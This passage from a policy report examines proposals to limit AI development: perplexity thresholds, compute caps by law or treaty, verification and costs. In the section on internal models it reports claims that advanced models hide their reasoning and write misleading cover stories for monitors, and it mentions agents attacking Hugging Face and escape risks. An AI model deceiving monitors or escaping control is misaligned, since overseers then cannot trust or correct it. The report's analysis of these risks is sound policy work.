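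Altman endorsed the essay. Microsoft was the first large rival to respond with data. Mustafa Suleyman reported that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, in a statement quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the scores are directly comparable.

Other companies use different tokenizers, which can make a worse model look better. Suppose two models read the same 12 bytes of text. The first divides it into three tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.9 per token, for a total of 2.7. The second divides it into four tokens and scores 0.7, for a total of 2.8. The second has the better score per token but predicts the whole text slightly less well. Suleyman therefore suggests that companies report bits per byte, which converts the total to bits and divides it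 by the number of bytes. The first model then scores about 0.32 and the second about 0.34.

Anthropic has not published its scores. Its recent share sale restricts what it can say publicly until 14 December, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may make disclosure risky even after that. He still wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, and suggests each could begin by showing how its own models have changed, without comparing them with other companies' models.

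### What perplexity leaves out

The main objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Reasoning at length before answering can let a model solve much harder problems without changing its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit just past GPT-4 would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2, although it is far more capable.

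The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned some of their worst behaviors in reinforcement learning. A developer that reached the limit could use its spare compute for more of this training, and its models might become more dangerous without any change in their score. A workable limit would also need tests of finished models, which Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" could include.

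Perplexity has become more informative again, because pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as rare confirmation from a large developer that pretraining can still improve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code is small.

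The size of an improvement is also hard to interpret. No model can reach a score of zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of a name, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.94 would close an eighth of the remaining gap, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would close half. A 0.05 improvement could therefore bring a much larger gain in ability near the lowest possible score.

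Nobody can predict a model's abilities from its score, either. Pachocki says it was not obvious that particular skills would appear where they did. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics at a score of around 0.76, but doubts that lower perplexity was necessarily the cause, since many other things were improving at the same time. A limit based on perplexity may prevent some accidents, but the number chosen would be partly a guess.

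### China, self-interest and the White House

Many American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead. Axios notes that open-weight models are closing the gap. If the best Chinese developer were eight months behind and did not join the agreement, American companies could stay at a limit for about eight months before that developer caught up. After that, the limit would only hold back the companies that observed it. This is a strong objection to a long slowdown by one country, but it also gives that country a reason to seek an agreement while it is still ahead.

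Others suspect the companies' motives. Freedom Bunker dismisses the warnings as scaremongering by insiders who "want everyone leashed". A shared limit could protect established companies if it came with rules that only they could afford to follow. OpenAI would also benefit from a standard built on its own test and tokenizer. But the developer with the most capable models would reach a perplexity limit first, and its rivals could then catch up. The limit would therefore be an odd way for OpenAI to protect its lead, unless the industry set it so far beyond current models that OpenAI could keep developing more capable ones for years.

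The companies also have commercial reasons to move quickly. Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so many people outside the industry could lose money in a slowdown. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. His administration has instead obtained voluntary promises from the largest companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Do Rosario reports that the Democrats' victories in the November elections may bring new safety bills, but a president can veto them. Until the law changes, a common limit would depend on companies keeping their word. That is enough if each company prefers to keep the limit when the others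 do, as in a stag hunt, but not if each gains by breaking it whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Moving compute to safer work

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, takes a position between the letter's signatories and their opponents. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI research may soon become fully automated. They are less sure how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be, and they have not decided whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They also worry that a political backlash could produce crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

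They set five tests for any policy that the government adopts now. It should

1. target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
3. cost little, or be useful anyway, if the danger turns out to be small;
4. avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

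A perplexity limit would have trouble with the first test because it would stop training at the same score for harmless and dangerous models. It might pass the fourth test if every serious competitor joined, but it would fail if only the careful ones did.

If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would have the government define when automated AI research poses severe risks. A company that reached this threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This addresses much of the complaint about waste, because the company's chips would keep running and could be used to test monitors or serve hospitals. Its next model might take longer to build, but people would get more use from the current one.

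The plan depends on telling risky research from safe research, and the two often overlap. Fist and colleagues therefore start with preparation. They want companies to disclose more about how far they have automated their research, and they want better technology for verifying compliance with an agreement. They also favour extending the American lead over China, which would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations. They advise against forcing companies to publish their scientific findings and would limit legal disclosure requirements to information about risks.

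### Models that stay inside the company

More than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources also say the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people and systems monitoring them.

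The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. But the sources' account is consistent with what Pachocki had written publicly about reasoning becoming harder to monitor, and with OpenAI's rapid releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 five days before he proposed the limit and began offering a version for everyday conversation the day after, according to Exame.

Keeping a model inside a company would reduce misuse by customers, but staff could still give it access to valuable systems or use it to build a more capable successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased research model. To prevent a similar escape, a limit would have to apply during training, before the company decides whether to release the model.

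The report led members of Congress to demand action. Senator Brian Schatz said waiting until the following year was indefensible, and Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

A week later, OpenAI went further than Pachocki's essay in a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry would revise as safety methods and people's abilities improved. The first test for going beyond a limit would be whether a developer could monitor its systems well enough. OpenAI wrote that it would be better to give up superintelligence than to risk losing control of humanity's future. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal gives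 no exact threshold or method for passing the test. Without those details, a rival cannot tell whether OpenAI's unreleased models would already exceed the limit.

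## Proposals to cap computing power by law or treaty

A limit that companies set for themselves lasts only as long as they all keep to it, so some proposals would have governments set one by law or treaty. Most of these proposals restrict compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how intelligent a model is. Three are detailed enough to examine closely. Aguirre would put a ceiling on the largest models. Researchers at MIRI would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, would have the United States and China slow down together.

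### Why compute is the lever

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. All are in the United States, China or places under the strong influence of one or the other. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts American ownership of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent in 2025.

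Better algorithms also make models more capable, and they are much harder to police than computing power. A researcher can email a new training method or remember it when she moves abroad. In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith calls algorithmic progress one of his biggest uncertainties about whether an international limit could work.

### Aguirre's two ceilings

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls for hard limits on both training and running AI. His example sets them at 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. The running limit reflects his worry that people cannot control a system that thinks far faster than they do. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so this limit allows one system the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. Training on that many chips would reach the training limit in 116 days.

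Aguirre would count the compute used to train one model toward the total for any model trained on its output. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model just under the ceiling and then use its output to train a second one, a technique called distillation, without counting the first model's compute. If the first took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second another 2 × 10²⁶, the second model's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁷, and it would be illegal.

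The United States would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the ceiling. It would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters of new chips would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep working. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would later take over setting the ceiling. It could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

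Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project in the United States could reach between 1 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at least 100 times the ceiling.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could go on using existing models, including some whose training exceeded the new limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

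The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council. Neither trusts the other, so most of the design concerns verification. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Auditors would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the excess at a monitored site, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones.

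The number 16 fits the thresholds reasonably well. Sixteen H100s working at the rate above would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A run that needed approval could therefore be completed on a hidden cluster of that size, but a forbidden one would be hard to complete.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to interview. The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that don't join. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" those countries' AI work by other means, which could include sabotage or force.

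The restrictions would stay in place until alignment research had a multi-year record of success. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan gives up useful technology and the United States' lead, and could expose secrets to inspectors. They also accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it, and propose starting with small steps that build confidence.

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 mainly restricts training, because it assumes that the models already in use are safe enough to keep running. They warn that once developers have trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would need to control inference too, which is more invasive. The assumption has become harder to defend since then, because OpenAI has released Astra, which it classes as having "Critical" hacking ability. If the treaty took effect today, governments would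 have to decide whether Astra could stay in service.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends its "Plan A" but does not forecast it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he and his colleagues put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

Under the deal, the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then track down existing chips, of which the forecasters expect them to find 98.5 per cent. Finally, they would move the chips into licensed data centres that each side can audit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. The first equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Verification would therefore use few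 resources, and most of what the countries give up would be the training that the deal prevents.

Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets AI keep improving. Both countries gradually raise a shared ceiling on capability until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AI systems monitor them. The plan therefore depends on containing very capable AI, but not a superintelligence, for about ten years.

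The two treaty designs treat research in opposite ways:

| | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | 10²⁴ FLOP for training | A ceiling on capability that rises by agreement |
| Research on better algorithms | Allowed, but the agency can lower the ceiling to compensate | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed in most cases, but companies must publish it |
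| How long | Until developers can guarantee safety | Possibly decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |

Publishing research makes unsafe work easier to spot and gives companies less reason to race for secrets. It also lets anyone with hidden chips use every discovery.

If the deal collapses, a new race would go much faster, because chip factories keep working throughout and the world might by then have 10 or 100 times as much compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that this matters little to someone who already thinks extinction is 99 per cent likely. For someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, the deal could make the danger much worse. In response, the AI Futures Project proposes destroying the chips built after the deal if it fails, using kill switches controlled by the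 rival government, which means each government would have to let its adversary disable a large part of its economy.

### A slowdown inside one country

Because a treaty could take years to negotiate, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four measures the US government could adopt on its own.

1. A temporary pause, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
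2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research.
3. A rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A limit on the risk that each company may run, as estimated by independent assessors.

The second measure is the most relevant to the complaint about waste. In Gan's reference case, a laboratory spends 50 per cent of its compute on capability research and 45 per cent on customers. Under these minimums, capability research would get at most 5 per cent and customers more than they do now. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on capability research would. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, progress would continue at about 45 per cent of its former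 pace.

Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would therefore also help its competitors. Auditors inside the companies would check how each one divided its computing power. They would also need to stop a company from running its models for a friendly customer that sent the output back as training data.

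The fourth measure is the group's favourite but also the hardest to carry out. The group's illustrative example allows each company a 1 per cent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40 per cent risk in about 17 months. The forecasters call this limit "enormously high", but in the same example an unrestricted race would carry a 75 per cent risk. Nobody has shown that assessors can measure such a risk, and companies would press them for low estimates.

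How long the United States could act alone depends on how quickly China would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. MIRI's researchers expect catching up to take only about six months.

### How fast better algorithms wear down a cap

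Suppose a government caps compute at one hundredth of what a dangerous system needs today. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same system needs a third as much compute after one year and a ninth after two. It fits under the cap after ln(100)/ln(3) years, or about 4.2 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Life of a 100-fold margin | Life of a 1,000-fold margin |
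|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Slow end of the measured range | 7.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 3 times | Central estimate | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | Just beyond the fast end of the range | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | An assumption, to test an extreme case | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |

The measured range comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which both MIRI's researchers and Carlsmith use. The study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold gain each year, and halving every five months is about a 5.3-fold gain. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly above the top of that range.

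If algorithms became sixteen times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given result would halve every three months. Ho and colleagues credit a single discovery, the transformer network design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving. A discovery that large in a year of otherwise ordinary progress would make algorithms about 22 times as efficient, but sustaining a sixteenfold rate would take something similar almost every year. AI systems that automated AI research might sustain that rate. A cap might equally slow progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Carlsmith expects this to happen if a pause reduces the compute available for experiments.

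The starting margin is even less certain than the rate. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous system, which is why they set their threshold so low. If a government thinks it has a 100-fold margin but really has a tenfold one, then at the central rate the cap lasts 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

A government could tighten the cap every year to keep pace. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after five years, roughly the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip after two and a half years. Inspectors would soon have to search for ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. They therefore propose banning research, as the only way to stop the cap's erosion at its source.

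### Hidden chips and published models

The same calculation applies to the 1.5 per cent of chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. If a secret project had 1.5 per cent of the compute behind today's best model, it could match that model in just under four years if algorithms improved threefold a year. Astral Codex Ten reports a more reassuring estimate, that a hidden project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. That estimate is longer partly because starting an intelligence explosion is much harder than matching today's best model. But it also depends on Plan A slowing the progress of algorithms while companies publish their research, a combination nobody has tried.

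Open-weight models create another gap. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If every leading developer stopped at a cap, open-weight developers could reach the same level within months and publish models that anyone could run without an auditor. A cap therefore has to be low enough that a model just below it would be tolerable if everyone had it, or be paired with a ban on publishing the strongest permitted models. Neither would recall models already in circulation, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about five times the compute that MIRI's draft would allow.

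### What export controls have achieved

The United States has already tried to restrict another country's compute. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a slower chip that met the first version of the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, though the government had banned further sales of the chip in 2023. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, another reduced chip, and in July it said it would allow them again.

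Chip controls have had mixed results. America's 75 per cent share of compute is consistent with the controls working, although American companies also spent far more on chips. But Chinese developers are only four to eight months behind in capability. A country with less compute can learn from its rival's models and algorithms, so restricting chips does more to stop it from taking the lead than from staying close behind. No one can observe how small the gap would be without the controls.

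A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. China never agreed to the controls and has a strong incentive to evade them, whereas a treaty would subject both sides to inspections and the same limit. But the US reversals on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip show how quickly a government can change its policy on compute, and a cap meant to last ten years would have to survive several elections.

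### The claim that technology takes its own course

The most general argument against a cap is that nobody can hold back a useful technology for long. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, defended this view in its 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*.

1. People discover a technology soon after its prerequisites exist, whoever they are and whatever they intend.
2. Societies that adopt a powerful technology outcompete those that refuse it.
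3. AI that can do most human work would be extremely powerful.
4. Someone will therefore build it, whatever governments decide.

The history of invention offers some support. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, so the world would have had telephones without Bell.

Governments have held some technologies back. Aguirre mentions nuclear and space weapons, human genetic engineering, and eugenics. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. After a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court in China sent him to prison.

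A determinist can reply that cloned people would earn nobody much money, while AI already earns its developers billions. Nuclear power is a better test because it is both valuable and militarily relevant. Public fear and strict rules kept it far smaller than its supporters expected in the 1960s, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Countries can therefore refuse a lucrative technology, though refusing may do harm, since coal plants often supplied the power instead. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years. That treaty had no inspections, the flaw that MIRI's draft and Plan A are designed above all to avoid.

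Even if Mechanize is right, its argument leaves room for a useful delay, as Sutton's claim about succession does.

### Carlsmith on restraint and its dangers

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks a large coalition could be fairly confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years. He doubts it could do so for decades, because algorithms improve and governments change. He thinks today's politics could change, and notes that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War.

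He also describes a problem with ending a restriction safely. Within one country, a company can show a regulator evidence that its next model is safe, and the regulator can keep the company's secrets. Rival countries have no such neutral party. If American developers had to show their methods to an international body, the United States would assume that China would soon have them, and any secret Chinese project would advance. The leading country might therefore prefer a permanent ban to one it could end only by revealing its secrets.

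Carlsmith's main worry is concentrated power. A regulator that approves aircraft doesn't build them, so its role gives it no military power. An international AI body might find it harder to stay separate from the work it regulates, and governments could end up merging AI development into one project or letting one country enforce the rules with AI-powered weapons. Ensuring that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than tracking chips. He also fears that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian states.

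Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, since an aligned superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, governments would be building the surveillance long before it was needed. The worry also applies more to some of the three designs than to others. Counting chips in large data centres intrudes on a few companies, whereas banning research, the measure that would make a cap last longest, intrudes on thousands of people and so is the most open to abuse.

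### What a cap would cost

Under a cap on training, developers can still improve existing products. Aguirre expects a large industry in specialised tools, but acknowledges that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

On a rough calculation, a fixed cap on training compute might slow general progress by more than half. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a 15-fold increase in compute each year. Once developers reach the cap, only the threefold gain remains. On a logarithmic scale, progress would then continue at ln(3)/ln(15), or about 41 per cent, of its former pace, so ten years' worth would take nearly 25. If the government cut the cap to a third of its level each year, progress from these two sources would stop. Tightening the cap would give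 up more of the benefits of progress, but a fixed cap would eventually fail as algorithms improved.

Whether a long halt is worthwhile depends heavily on the starting risk. In the earlier break-even example, each year's delay had to lower the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, so a ten-year halt would have to lower it by 7.6 points. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 per cent. On those figures, the halt easily meets that threshold. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent risk is unacceptable, but at that level a ten-year halt would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk to break even. At 5 per cent, it could not break even unless AI would save fewer lives than the example assumes or future generations are counted.

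### What the law requires now

No major law yet caps the compute developers may use. Existing laws use compute thresholds to set which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. An American executive order of 2023 required reports above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

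Better algorithms also make these thresholds less effective. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, in two years a developer could use about 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today, and the European presumption would no longer cover the new model. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it judges equally capable.
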